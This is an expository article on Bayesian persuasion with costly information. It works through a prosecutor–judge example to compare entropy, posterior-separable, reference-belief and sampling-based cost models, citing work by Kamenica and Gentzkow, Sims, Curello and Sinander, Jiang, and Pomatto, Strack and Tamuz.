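# Bayesian persuasion when information is costly to produce or to process

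## The persuasion game and how the cost of information is measured

Bayesian persuasion is an economic model of how one party, the sender, can influence another, the receiver, by choosing what evidence she will see. He cannot pay her, threaten her or lie to her, and she knows his goal. She updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities given new evidence, and then takes the action that is best for her. The sender can still gain from his choice of evidence. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, gave the theory its standard form.

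The basic model of Bayesian persuasion treats evidence as free, both for the sender to produce and for the receiver to take in. Real investigations cost money, and a judge with a thousand-page file has to decide how much of it to read. Later models that include these costs need the free-information game as a benchmark and a way to measure how much information a piece of evidence carries.

### The game

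The sender and receiver start with the same prior, a probability for each possible state of the world. Neither knows the true state. The sender then chooses a signal, which in this literature means a rule, fixed in advance, that gives the probability of each message in each state. A signal is therefore more like the design of a test than a test result. The receiver sees which signal the sender chose, then sees one message drawn at random according to that rule. She updates her prior to a posterior, her probability for each state after the message, and chooses an action. If two actions are equally good for her, Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she takes the one the sender prefers.

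The running example is a courtroom. A prosecutor gets a payoff of 1 if the judge convicts and 0 if she acquits, whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge gets 1 for convicting the guilty or acquitting the innocent and 0 otherwise, so she is willing to convict if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both put the prior probability of guilt at 0.3. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, including whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order, and what to ask an expert witness. The law requires him to report the full outcome.

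With no investigation, the judge acquits every defendant. With an investigation that always uncovers the truth, she convicts 30% of them. The prosecutor can raise the conviction rate to 60% by choosing a different investigation.

The prosecutor's best investigation has two possible outcomes, i (pointing to innocence) and g (pointing to guilt). A guilty defendant always produces g. An innocent one produces i with probability 4/7 and g with probability 3/7. If 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, all 30 produce g, as do 30 of the 70 innocent ones, and the other 40 produce i. When the judge sees i, she is certain the defendant is innocent and acquits. When she sees g, her posterior probability of guilt is exactly 0.5, because half of the 60 defendants who produce g are guilty, and she convicts. She therefore convicts 60 defendants, even though she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor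 designed the investigation to get this result.

The prosecutor has not fooled the judge, and she is no worse off. Without evidence she would have acquitted all 100 defendants and been right about 70. With it she is right about 40 acquittals and 30 convictions, which is again 70, so her expected payoff stays at 0.70. However, her errors are now 30 convictions of innocent people instead of 30 acquittals of guilty ones. The example weighs those errors equally, which many real judges would not, and the result depends heavily on this assumption. If the judge convicted only at a posterior of 0.9 or more, the prosecutor could win convictions in at most a third of cases (0.3/0.9).

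### Choosing posteriors directly

Bayes' rule puts one restriction on the sender, which is that the receiver's posterior, averaged over the messages he might produce, must equal her prior. Here, 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, gives the intuition that anyone who expects new information to shift her belief in a particular direction should have shifted it already.

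There is no other restriction. Pick any posteriors, with any probabilities, that average to the prior, and some signal produces them. The proof is a recipe. Write μ₀(ω) for the prior probability of state ω, μₛ(ω) for the posterior that message s should lead to, and τₛ for the probability with which s should occur. Then let the signal send s in state ω with probability

π(s | ω) = μₛ(ω) · τₛ / μ₀(ω).

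This is Bayes' rule in reverse. For each state, the numerators summed over all messages give the average posterior, which equals the prior by assumption. Dividing by the prior therefore gives probabilities that add to one, so the signal is valid. In the prosecutor's case, the probability of g is 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.3 = 1 when the defendant is guilty and 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7 when the defendant is innocent.

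So the sender can choose posteriors first and then work out the investigation, instead of searching through every possible investigation. Let v̂(μ) be the payoff he expects when the receiver's posterior is μ. In the court example, where μ is the probability of guilt, v̂ is 0 below 0.5 and 1 from 0.5 upward. If he splits the prior into two posteriors, his expected payoff is the height, at the prior, of the straight line joining the two corresponding points on the graph of v̂. His best payoff is the greatest height that any such line reaches there. The concavification of v̂, which is the smallest concave function lying on or above it, gives this greatest height for every prior. The term comes from Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, who used very similar mathematics to study repeated games in which only one player knows which game they are playing.

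In the court example, the concavification equals 2μ for μ from 0 to 0.5 and 1 for higher μ. At the prior of 0.3 it equals 0.6, which is the prosecutor's conviction rate under his best signal. That signal produces posteriors of 0 and 0.5, the two ends of the sloping segment.

The same graph shows why he wants those two. If g left the judge strictly in favour of convicting, he could send g for a few more innocent defendants and she would still convict every time. If i left any doubt about innocence, some guilty defendants would be acquitted under i, and sending g for them instead would raise the number of convictions and make g more convincing. He also never needs more messages than the judge has verdicts. If two messages lead to the same verdict, he can merge them and that verdict remains best for her, so an optimal signal amounts to a recommendation she is willing to follow.

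Persuasion does not always help the sender. A judge whose prior belief in guilt is 0.5 or above convicts anyway. More generally, the sender does best to reveal nothing if v̂ is concave and everything if it is convex. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's lobbying example, the best choice switches abruptly between the two. A politician wants to match her policy to the socially best one, ω, and loses the square of the gap. A lobbyist wants the policy αω + (1 − α)ω\*, where ω\* is his own target, beyond the feasible range. Leaving aside terms that no signal can change, his payoff is (2α − 1) times the square of the politician's expectation of ω. This is convex when α is above one half, so he commissions a study that reveals everything, and concave when α is below one half, so he commissions no study, however extreme ω\* is.

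### Commitment

The prosecutor's 60% conviction rate depends on commitment, meaning that once he has chosen an investigation, he cannot change it or hide its outcome. If he could report whatever he liked, he would announce g even when the outcome was i. The judge would then learn nothing from hearing g, so her belief would stay at 0.3 and she would acquit everyone.

Kamenica and Gentzkow defend the commitment assumption partly with cases where it roughly holds. In *Brady v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors must disclose material evidence favourable to the accused. Drug companies must register the design of a clinical trial before they enrol anyone. Schools announce a grading scheme before they know the grades. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that the assumption is weaker than it looks, because the equilibrium outcomes are the same even if the sender can withhold some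 or all of a result, as long as the receiver knows which signal he chose and can verify whatever he reports. The sender also would not want to gather more information after seeing the message from an optimal signal. If he cannot commit at all, the model still gives an upper bound on what he could gain from any form of communication.

The prosecutor's control over the evidence is more fragile. If an unexpected witness comes forward, he must disclose the testimony under *Brady*, even if he never wanted it to exist. A judge who has just seen g is exactly indifferent between convicting and acquitting, so even a little more information would be useful. The free-information solution holds because nobody in the model can supply more information.

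### Entropy and its relatives

The usual measure of information comes from Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication. Its starting point is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a defendant who is guilty with probability p,

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

Entropy is zero when p is 0 or 1 and highest at p = 0.5, where it equals ln 2, about 0.693. At the courtroom prior it is 0.611. These values are in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. One bit is about 0.693 nats.

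The mutual information between two variables is the expected fall in the entropy of one from observing the other. After i, the judge has no uncertainty left. After g, her entropy rises from 0.611 to 0.693. A single message can therefore leave her less certain, although a signal cannot do so on average. Her expected entropy after the prosecutor's message is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.693 = 0.416, so the mutual information between the message and the defendant's guilt is 0.611 − 0.416 = 0.195. For a fully revealing investigation, it would be 0.611.

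The KL divergence, named after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler, gives the same total. KL(p‖q), the sum over states of p ln(p/q), measures how far the probability distribution p is from q. The divergence is 0.087 for a judge who moves from 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.357 for one who moves from 0.3 to 0. Weighting these by 0.6 and 0.4 gives 0.195 again. The two measures can differ for a single message, since message g raises entropy by 0.082 while a divergence is never negative, but their averages always match. *Modeling information acquisition* (2025) accordingly treats mutual information as the expected KL divergence of the posterior from the prior.

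Reductions in entropy also add up across stages. If a later hearing settled every case that g leaves open, it would remove another 0.416 nats on average. Together with the 0.195 nats that g removes, that makes 0.611, the same as learning the truth in one step. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in their review of the field, *Rational Inattention*, single out this property as what distinguishes entropy from other reasonable measures.

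### Quantity and usefulness

None of these numbers measures how useful the evidence is. The prosecutor's signal removes nearly a third of the judge's uncertainty but does not change her payoff. To compare the usefulness of signals, economists use an ordering that the statistician David Blackwell developed in the early 1950s.

One signal is a garbling of another if somebody could produce it from the other by adding noise or merging messages, without looking at the state again. The prosecutor's investigation is a garbling of a fully revealing one because it can be produced by relabeling three in seven of the innocent as g. Turning a quarter of the remaining i messages into g garbles it further. Message g then covers 70 defendants, of whom 30 are guilty, and the posterior after it drops to 0.43, so this modest extra noise leads the judge to acquit everybody.

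Liang measures the value of a signal as a decision-maker's best expected payoff with it minus her best expected payoff without it. One signal is more informative than another if its value is at least as high for every decision and every prior. Blackwell's theorem is that this holds exactly when the less informative signal is a garbling of the more informative one, and exactly when the more informative one spreads the posteriors further around the same average.

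Many pairs of signals cannot be ranked. A DNA test might match a third of the guilty and none of the innocent. A match then proves guilt, and the absence of a match lowers the probability of guilt to 0.22.

| Investigation | Posterior of guilt (how often) | Convictions | Judge's payoff | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 (always) | 0% | 0.70 | 0 |
| Prosecutor's best | 0 (40%), 0.5 (60%) | 60% | 0.70 | 0.195 |
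| Prosecutor's best, with added noise | 0 (30%), 0.43 (70%) | 0% | 0.70 | 0.133 |
| DNA test | 0.22 (90%), 1 (10%) | 10% | 0.80 | 0.134 |
| Fully revealing | 0 (70%), 1 (30%) | 30% | 1.00 | 0.611 |

The DNA test carries less information in nats than the prosecutor's best signal, yet the judge is better off with it. A much harsher judge, who convicts whenever the probability of guilt reaches 0.1, would prefer the prosecutor's signal. It clears 40 in 100 defendants whom she would otherwise have convicted, while the DNA test is useless to her because she convicts whatever the result. Blackwell's order therefore does not rank the two signals, although entropy ranks every pair. Using entropy to measure the cost of information is an assumption about how hard evidence is to produce or absorb, which is separate from how much the evidence is worth.

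Entropy reduction is the leading example of a posterior-separable cost, which equals the expected value of some function of the posterior. *The Indirect Cost of Information* (2018), using terms from Andrew Caplin, Mark Dean and co-authors, distinguishes a general and a uniform version. In the general version, the function may change with the prior, as the KL divergence from the prior does. A uniformly posterior-separable cost uses a single convex function for all priors, and the cost of a signal is the expected value of that function at the posterior minus its value at the prior. *Posterior-Separable Costs and Menu Preferences* (2025) gives mutual information as the standard case, with the negative of entropy as the function. In *Costly Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2013) mention residual variance, the sum of μ(1 − μ) over the states, as another natural measure of uncertainty. Residual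 variance is 0.42 at the courtroom prior and averages 0.30 after the prosecutor's message, so his signal reduces it by 0.12.

Economists like this class of costs for two reasons. First, a convex function has a higher average when the posteriors are more spread out, so a signal that is more informative in Blackwell's sense never costs less. Second, the cost can be assigned to each posterior separately, so a modeller can subtract it from v̂ and concavify the difference. Gentzkow and Kamenica use this method for a sender who bears the cost of the signal.

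### Rational inattention

Herbert Simon argued in a 1971 essay that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Information uses up its recipients' attention, so the more information there is, the more carefully they have to ration that attention. Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload: Thoughts from Herb Simon* (2015) quotes the essay at length, including Simon's claim that when information is abundant, most of its cost falls on the recipient. He used to suggest that his friends calculate what the *New York Times* cost them, including their reading time, and they were alarmed by the answer but kept their subscriptions.

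Christopher Sims modeled the idea in *Implications of rational inattention* (Sims, 2003) by letting a person's actions depend on her observations only through a channel of finite Shannon capacity. This limits the mutual information between what happens in the world and what she does. He wanted to explain why people react so slowly to economic news that is freely available. In *Rational Inattention* (Sims, 2006), he argues that such a person chooses the kind of uncertainty she faces as well as the amount, so she can be precise where mistakes do the most harm and vague elsewhere.

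Rational inattention means choosing what to learn by weighing better decisions against the cost of learning. Many later models replace Sims's ceiling on information with a cost, λ, for each unit of uncertainty removed. In the solution Maćkowiak and colleagues give for a choice among a finite set of actions, a person in state x takes action a with probability proportional to P(a) · exp(U(a, x)/λ), where U is her payoff and P(a) is her overall probability of taking a. She makes mistakes at random, but fewer when the stakes are high, and she favours actions that looked good before she learned anything.

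If the judge has the complete case file, with no prosecutor to arrange it, and λ is 0.5, her best plan is to read until her probability of guilt reaches either 0.12 or 0.88. She then convicts 70% of the guilty and 4% of the innocent, and is right 88% of the time. Reading removes 0.246 nats of uncertainty and costs her 0.12, for a net payoff of 0.76, compared with 0.70 if she acquitted everyone without reading. The prosecutor's signal conveyed a similar amount of information, 0.195 nats, but was worth nothing to her because she did not choose the questions it answered. As λ rises, she reads less and accepts more doubt, and once it passes about 1.18 she acquits everyone without reading.

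A person too limited to read the file may also be unable to work out the ideal way of reading it. Maćkowiak and colleagues answer that the theory is an "as-if" model, best suited to repeated decisions where plenty of information is available, such as a personnel manager going through hundreds of CVs. They think it fits sudden, one-off decisions poorly. They also regard entropy as a benchmark with alternatives, since it makes telling 49 balls from 51 no harder than telling 10 from 90.

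### Where the cost falls

Sims warned in 2006 against treating all information costs as the same. He distinguished the effort of using information already freely available from the price of the "wiring" that brings it in (subscriptions, telephone lines) and from the cost of investigating something nobody yet knows. A clinical trial costs far more than stepping outside to check for rain, even though each yields one bit if both answers were equally likely beforehand.

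Costs can arise in four places in a persuasion game. One is the production of evidence, which the sender may have to pay for. A prosecutor, for example, pays more for more precise forensic work. Here k is the sender's cost per unit of uncertainty removed, and λ is the receiver's.

The receiver may incur a cost for decoding the sender's message or for learning about the state from the material he supplies, and the two costs can differ greatly. Under the prosecutor's best signal, g comes up 60% of the time, so finding out for certain which message he sent removes 0.673 nats of uncertainty about the message. Only 0.195 nats of that concern guilt. The rest comes from the random assignment of innocent defendants to g or i. A cost of decoding applies to all 0.673 nats, while a cost of learning about guilt applies only to the 0.195. With a fully revealing investigation both figures are 0.611, so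 the prosecutor's less informative signal is costlier to decode.

Finally, the receiver may investigate independently, as when the judge calls her own expert, and then the sender no longer controls everything she sees. Which of these costs is present determines whether costly information helps or hurts the prosecutor and whether the judge ends up better or worse informed.

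## When the sender pays to produce evidence

A prosecutor who pays for his own investigation has to weigh the convictions he expects from it against its cost. *Costly Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, *American Economic Review*, 2014) shows that the graphical method for solving the game with free information still works here if the cost of a signal is proportional to the uncertainty it removes.

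### Charging each posterior

Concavification relies on the prosecutor's payoff depending only on the judge's posterior. She convicts once she puts the probability of guilt at 0.5, and he gets 1 however she reached that belief. With arbitrary costs, his payoff can also depend on the investigation. Suppose two investigations both leave her at 0.5 after message g, but after message i one proves innocence and the other leaves a 10% chance of guilt. If they cost different amounts, his payoff at 0.5, net of costs, depends on which one he ran. There is then no single curve relating his payoff to her posterior, and he has to compare whole investigations one at a time.

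Gentzkow and Kamenica therefore assume that a signal costs k times the expected fall in H, where H is any concave function of beliefs. Concavity guarantees that information never raises uncertainty on average. If the starting point is the prior μ₀, the prosecutor's payoff net of cost at each posterior μ is

w(μ) = v̂(μ) − k[H(μ₀) − H(μ)].

The average of w over the posteriors is the sender's expected payoff minus the full cost of the signal. He can therefore concavify w as he did v̂, and investigating is worthwhile only if the concavification lies above w at the prior.

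The cost assigned to a posterior can be negative. Suppose H is entropy and the prosecutor runs the investigation that would be best for him if it were free. Message i then costs 0.611k, while message g, which leaves the judge less certain than before, costs −0.082k. Only the average cost, 0.195k, is meaningful, because adding a linear function to H would change the individual costs but not their average, since the posteriors always average to the prior.

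The assumption excludes some reasonable costs. In an example from Gentzkow and Kamenica, there are two states, L and R. The signal sends message l in state L with probability ρ_L and message r in state R with probability ρ_R, and it costs ρ_L + ρ_R. No choice of H reproduces this cost. To see why, suppose both probabilities are one half. The signal is then a coin toss that removes no uncertainty, yet it costs 1. If both probabilities are zero, the signal costs nothing, even though a signal that is always wrong is just as informative as one that is always right.

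The example is less of a problem than it looks. If the sender labels his messages sensibly, so that the accuracies add up to at least 1, the cost is a fixed fee of 1 plus a remainder of ρ_L + ρ_R − 1. The remainder fits the assumption because it is the expected fall in 2·min(p, 1 − p), where p is the probability of L, for someone who starts from even odds. The sender can ignore the fixed fee when finding his best signal, and then check that his gain covers it.

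Other costs cannot be split up this way. *Axiomatic Foundations of Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) defines costly persuasion with an almost unrestricted cost for each information structure. This definition is general enough to describe how a sender ranks his options, but it does not provide a curve from which he can read off the best signal.

### The courtroom with a bill for the investigation

Suppose the prosecutor pays k per nat of entropy removed, starting from the prior of 0.3. His payoff from a conviction is 1, so at k = 2 a nat costs as much as two convictions are worth. Gentzkow and Kamenica start from a different belief in their version of the example, so the numbers here are not theirs.

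The posterior after g stays at 0.5. Anything lower loses the conviction, and anything higher costs more and convicts fewer people. What he can adjust is m, the posterior after i. On the graph, the best m is the point where a straight line from the top of the jump at 0.5 just touches the curve to its left. The constant kH(0.3) shifts the whole graph equally, so it can be dropped. The top of the jump is then at height 1 + k ln 2, and the curve on the left is kH, whose slope at m is k ln((1 − m)/m). The line touches when

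kH(m) + k(0.5 − m) ln((1 − m)/m) = 1 + k ln 2.

Most of the left-hand side cancels, leaving −(k/2) ln(m(1 − m)). Rearranging gives

4m(1 − m) = exp(−2/k).

The relevant solution is the one below 0.5. Because the posteriors must average 0.3, the conviction rate is (0.3 − m)/(0.5 − m). At k = 2, for example, exp(−1) is 0.368, so m is 0.102 and the rate is 0.198/0.398, or just under 50%.

| k | Posterior after i | Convictions | Uncertainty removed (nats) | Prosecutor's payoff after costs |
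|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60% | 0.195 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 57% | 0.151 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 50% | 0.100 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 30% | 0.040 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 6% | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| 11.5 or more | no investigation | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The last row begins where m reaches the prior, 0.3. Setting m = 0.3 in the equation gives exp(−2/k) = 0.84, so k is about 11.47. Above that value, even the slightest investigation costs more than the convictions it would produce are worth.

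The prosecutor saves money by no longer making i conclusive evidence of innocence. At k = 2, about 25 of the 30 guilty defendants in every hundred produce g, as do about 25 of the 70 innocent ones. The other five or so guilty defendants produce i and go free. If he used the investigation that was best when evidence was free, he would convict 60, but his payoff would be 0.21 instead of 0.30, and it would become negative once k passed about 3.1.

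The judge's payoff is 0.70 in every row because she acquits after i, as she would without any evidence, and is indifferent after g. Higher costs change which mistakes she makes. As k rises from 0 to 10, wrongful convictions fall from 30 to 3 per hundred cases, while wrongful acquittals rise from 0 to 27.

How quickly the prosecutor cuts back depends on the measure of uncertainty. The slope of the entropy curve is infinite at zero, so removing the last doubt about innocence isn't worth it at any positive k. *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* (2025) instead sets the sender's cost in proportion to the variance of the posterior, which with two states is half the expected fall in residual variance. If the prosecutor pays k per unit of variance, his best m is zero up to k = 4 and 0.5 − 1/√k after that, until he gives up at k = 25.

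The two values of k are in different units, but the resulting costs are comparable. Under variance at k = 4, the investigation the prosecutor would choose if information were free costs him 0.24, and he still runs it unchanged. Under entropy at k = 1, the same investigation would cost only 0.195, yet he prefers a less thorough one. Gentzkow and Kamenica attribute the fall in convictions to definitive proof of innocence becoming prohibitively costly. That explanation holds for entropy, but it reflects their choice of cost measure as much as costly evidence in general.

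### Measuring from a fixed belief

In the calculation above, the cost of an investigation depends on what everyone believed beforehand. Gentzkow and Kamenica consider this inappropriate when the cost stands for physical resources, such as those used in a drug trial. A trial with a given design should cost the same whether doctors were hopeful or sceptical about the drug.

When the cost of an investigation depends on the prior, changing the prior can even reverse which of two investigations costs more, which would be strange for a laboratory's prices. At the courtroom prior of 0.3, the DNA test that matches a third of the guilty removes less uncertainty than the investigation the prosecutor would choose if investigations were free, so the test costs less. At a prior of 0.05, the test removes more uncertainty than that same investigation, 0.053 nats against 0.041, so it costs more.

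The difficulty also arises outside the courtroom. In *Experimental Cost of Information*, Denti, Marinacci and Rustichini (2022) compare costs that depend on the experiment with costs that depend on the distribution of posteriors. They show that in many cases of interest, the posterior-based cost is inconsistent with any underlying model in which the experiments themselves are costly. They trace known problems with rational inattention in games to this inconsistency, because players' prior beliefs in a game can depend on how others play.

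Gentzkow and Kamenica avoid the problem by fixing a reference belief, μ\*. The cost of a signal is k times the uncertainty it would remove, on average, for an imaginary observer who starts from μ\*. In their courtroom example, the observer starts by thinking guilt and innocence equally likely, while the prosecutor and judge start from a 0.3 probability of guilt.

This creates a new difficulty for the graph, whose horizontal axis is the judge's posterior and not the observer's. Gentzkow and Kamenica borrow the solution from work on people who openly disagree. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors*, study a sender and receiver with different priors who nevertheless agree on how likely each message is in each state. In that case, anyone who knows both priors and one person's posterior can work out the other's, without knowing what the signal or the message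 was. If the judge's posterior is μₛ, the observer's is

μ\*ₛ(ω) = μₛ(ω) · [μ\*(ω)/μ₀(ω)] / R,

where R is the sum of μₛ(ω) · [μ\*(ω)/μ₀(ω)] over all the states. When the judge is at 0.5, the observer is at 0.7. When the judge is certain of innocence, so is the observer.

In their December 2013 draft, Gentzkow and Kamenica use this conversion to find the prosecutor's best investigation at k = 2. It produces posteriors of 0.15 and 0.5, and the judge convicts in 43% of cases. They report that at k = 10 the prosecutor does best not to investigate.

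The draft's cost formula seems to contain a mistake. It averages the observer's uncertainty over messages using the probabilities that the prosecutor and judge assign to them, when it should use the observer's. Under the investigation the prosecutor would choose if investigating were free, g has a probability of 0.6 under the prior but 0.71 under the reference belief, because the observer expects more defendants to be guilty. The correct expected fall in the observer's entropy is 0.257 nats, while the draft's formula gives 0.327.

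To correct the formula, one multiplies the charge at each posterior by the probability of the message under the reference belief divided by its probability under the prior. Alonso and Câmara show that this ratio is R, the same quantity that appears in the denominator of the conversion. The corrected net payoff is therefore

w(μₛ) = v̂(μₛ) − k · R · [H(μ\*) − H(μ\*ₛ)].

With this formula, the low posterior at k = 2 is about 0.13 instead of 0.15, and the conviction rate is 46% instead of 43%. At k = 10, a slight investigation is still worthwhile, with a low posterior of about 0.298 and a conviction rate just under 1%. The prosecutor stops investigating when k reaches about 10.2. Under the uncorrected formula with natural logarithms, he would still investigate a little until k reached about 12.2, so the draft's claim about k = 10 does not follow from either version.

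The draft's main result still holds. R depends only on the judge's posterior and the two starting beliefs, so the cost still separates into one term for each posterior, and concavification still finds the best signal. The choice of reference belief moderately affects the answer. At k = 2, the judge convicts 50% of defendants when the reference belief is the prior and 46% when it is even odds.

### What a higher price does

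Raising k makes every informative signal more expensive without making any of them more persuasive, so the sender's best net payoff falls, or stays the same if he was not investigating anyway. Gentzkow and Kamenica add that his payoff before costs cannot rise either, so the prosecutor wins no more convictions than before.

The proof is short. Let V₁ be the sender's expected payoff before costs, and C₁ the uncertainty removed, under his best signal at a low price k₁. Let V₂ and C₂ be the same quantities at a higher price k₂. Each signal must be at least as good as the other at its own price:

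V₁ − k₁C₁ ≥ V₂ − k₁C₂ and V₂ − k₂C₂ ≥ V₁ − k₂C₁.

Adding the two inequalities gives (k₂ − k₁)(C₁ − C₂) ≥ 0, so the sender removes no more uncertainty at the higher price. The first inequality then implies V₁ ≥ V₂. Ties aside, the signal he chooses at the higher price also cannot be more informative in Blackwell's sense, since a more informative signal would remove more uncertainty.

This leaves open whether the new signal is less informative or simply different. In the courtroom it is less informative. The investigation at k = 2 is a garbling of the one at k = 0, because the prosecutor could produce it by randomly relabeling about 17% of the g messages as i. Curello and Sinander (2022), in *The comparative statics of persuasion*, prove that the new signal is less informative in every two-state problem, whatever the shape of the sender's payoff. For changes in cost of this kind, they credit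 the result to earlier work by Yoder.

With two states, the sender chooses posteriors closer to the prior when information costs more. In *Bayesian Persuasion under Bias Management* (2026), the sender can also pay to change the receiver's bias. A higher cost of information in that model raises the low posterior and lowers the high one, and the sender relies more on changing the bias. In the courtroom example, only the low posterior moves, because the judge's threshold keeps the high one at 0.5.

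With more than two states, the sender has more ways to cut the cost of evidence. He may stop investigating one question and start on another, in which case neither the old signal nor the new one is a garbling of the other. Curello and Sinander show that the two-state result fails once beliefs can vary in more than one dimension. Even when only the average of a single uncertain quantity matters, they need an extra condition to guarantee the result for every prior. This condition, which they call the crater property, requires any dip in the graph of the sender's net payoff to be wide, shallow and steep-sided. An S-shaped curve satisfies it, but Curello and Sinander describe the condition as demanding.

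If higher costs always made the signal less informative, they could never benefit the receiver. They often hurt her, most obviously when she and the sender want the same thing. Suppose the prosecutor cared only about just verdicts and paid for entropy reduction measured from the prior. At k = 0.5 he would choose the same investigation that a judge with λ = 0.5 would choose for herself, and the verdict would be right 88% of the time instead of always. Above k = 1.18 he would not investigate, and the verdict would be right 70% of the time. The prosecutor who only wants convictions keeps investigating until k is about ten times higher, although his evidence is worth nothing to the judge.

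Gentzkow and Kamenica's appendix gives an example in which a higher cost helps the receiver. The state has two parts, left or right and up or down, with all four combinations equally likely. On each part, the receiver can pick a side or stay in the middle, and she cares much more about left–right than up–down. The sender gets 2 if she stays in the middle on left–right and picks the correct side on up–down, 0 if she stays in the middle on both, and 1 otherwise.

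When evidence is free, the sender reveals everything about up–down and nothing about left–right. When evidence has a small cost, his best signal includes some information about left–right, which moves the receiver off the middle on that dimension and so protects him from his worst outcome. Left–right is the dimension she cares about, so she ends up better off than when evidence is free.

The same thing can happen in court. Imagine a judge with two unsolved cases and time to decide only one. The theft has four equally likely suspects and the fraud has two. The judge convicts only on proof. She gets a payoff of 1 for convicting the thief and 2 for convicting the fraudster, so she decides the fraud case if the prosecutor proves both. The prosecutor gets 2 for a theft conviction and 1.5 for a fraud conviction, so he prefers the theft conviction.

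Proving who committed the theft removes ln 4 = 1.386 nats of uncertainty, and proving the fraud removes ln 2 = 0.693. The prosecutor therefore gets 2 − 1.386k from the theft and 1.5 − 0.693k from the fraud. No mixture of the two does better, because the judge acts only on proof. When k is below 0.72, he investigates only the theft, and the judge's payoff is 1. Between 0.72 and 2.16, he investigates only the fraud, because proving it requires removing less uncertainty, and her payoff rises to 2. Above 2.16, he investigates neither, and her payoff is 0.

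## Sampling costs, message costs and narrow channels

An entropy cost depends only on how much uncertainty an investigation removes, not on the work it takes. A real prosecutor pays for interviews and laboratory time. He may also lack a good way to pass on what he has learned, or the time to work out which facts would persuade. Some of these burdens change which investigation is best for him in ways that an entropy cost does not.

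### Paying by the draw

In the 1940s Abraham Wald studied investigators who take one noisy observation at a time and stop when the evidence is strong enough in either direction. Suppose the prosecutor interviews witnesses who are each independently right three times out of four. An incriminating statement triples the odds of guilt and an exculpatory one divides them by three, so each interview moves the logarithm of the odds up or down by ln 3, about 1.10. If the defendant is guilty, three moves in four are upward, and the average move is 0.55 upward. The expected number of interviews is then the average net change in the log odds before the prosecutor stops, divided by 0.55.

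Let P be the distribution of his final message when the defendant is guilty, and Q the distribution when the defendant is innocent. The average distance is KL(P‖Q) in the first case and KL(Q‖P) in the second. His expected bill is

μ₀ · C_g · KL(P‖Q) + (1 − μ₀) · C_b · KL(Q‖P),

where μ₀ is the prior probability of guilt. C_g is the average price of an interview when the defendant is guilty, divided by 0.55, and C_b is the same for an innocent defendant. This is a log-likelihood-ratio cost. Jiang (2024), in *Costly Persuasion by a Partially Informed Sender*, derives it from a sampling problem in which good news and bad news have different prices. "Good" means good for the sender's purpose, so for the prosecutor it means evidence of guilt. In a drug trial, bad news costs the company more, because it has to treat patients who do not recover with existing drugs. Good news costs an entrepreneur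 more if the engineers earn a bonus for each feature that works.

In the courtroom example, the posterior after message g stays at 0.5, as it did under the entropy cost, and the same tangent-line method gives the posterior after message i. The table covers the case where the prosecutor starts out knowing no more than the judge.

| C_g (guilty) | C_b (innocent) | Posterior after i | Convictions |
|---|---|---|---|
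| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 56% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.21 | 31% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 36% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.23 | 26% |
| 2.63 or more | the same | no investigation | 0% |

The prosecutor does better when incriminating evidence costs more than exculpatory evidence, because 70% of defendants are innocent and he therefore receives more exculpatory evidence. When both kinds have a cost of 1, innocent defendants account for two thirds of his total cost.

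No number of fallible witnesses can establish guilt or innocence with certainty, so any investigation that might do so has an infinite sampling cost. That rules out both the investigation the prosecutor would choose if evidence had no cost, in which the signal i proves innocence, and the DNA test that proves guilt. Both have a finite cost under the entropy model. The sampling model is more believable for interviews and clinical trials, but not for a case that one good alibi would settle.

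Jiang's sender starts with some private information, so the sender's choice of experiment can reveal it. If good news is not much more costly than bad, senders with favourable information choose more informative experiments than they would if that information were public, to stop senders with less favourable information from copying them. If good news is costly enough, they no longer do this, because the senders most likely to find good news also expect the highest costs. Senders with different information may then run the same experiment, and it can be less informative than the one an uninformed sender would choose. By Jiang's formula, the change occurs at a C_g of about 2.2 when C_b is 1.

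### What entropy gets wrong

Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018), in *The Cost of Information*, arrive at the same family of costs from assumptions about how costs should add up. Two independent signals should cost the sum of their separate costs, so calling 100 customers costs ten times as much as calling 10. A signal that works only half the time, and otherwise produces nothing, should cost half as much. They also require that equally informative signals cost the same and that costs vary continuously. The cost must then be

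the sum, over ordered pairs of states i and j, of β_ij · KL(P_i‖P_j),

where P_i is the distribution of messages in state i, and β_ij measures how hard it is to rule out j when i is true. For a doctor, β is larger for two viral infections than for a viral and a bacterial one. The formula contains no prior, so it needs no reference belief to serve as a physical cost. In Jiang's version the prior matters only because it determines how likely the sender is to face each of the two bills.

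Entropy fails the first of these requirements. Pomatto and colleagues consider a coin that comes up heads either 80% or 20% of the time, with both equally likely. One toss removes 0.193 nats of uncertainty about which coin it is. A million tosses remove at most 0.693, so under an entropy cost they cost less than four times as much as one. This is absurd if somebody has to toss the coin, but less so for a reader who only wants to know which coin it was. Pomatto and colleagues intend their own cost to apply to producing information, not to reading it.

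Entropy also ignores how similar two states are, as the example of the 49 and 51 balls showed. Suppose a driver is charged with exceeding a 50 km/h limit, and the state is the car's speed. Under an entropy cost, the prosecutor could buy a test whose result changes abruptly at the limit without paying more for it. For states that lie along a line, Pomatto and colleagues argue that β should be inversely proportional to the squared distance between them. Evidence that favours 51 over 50 then costs 1,600 times as much as equally strong evidence that favours 90 over 50.

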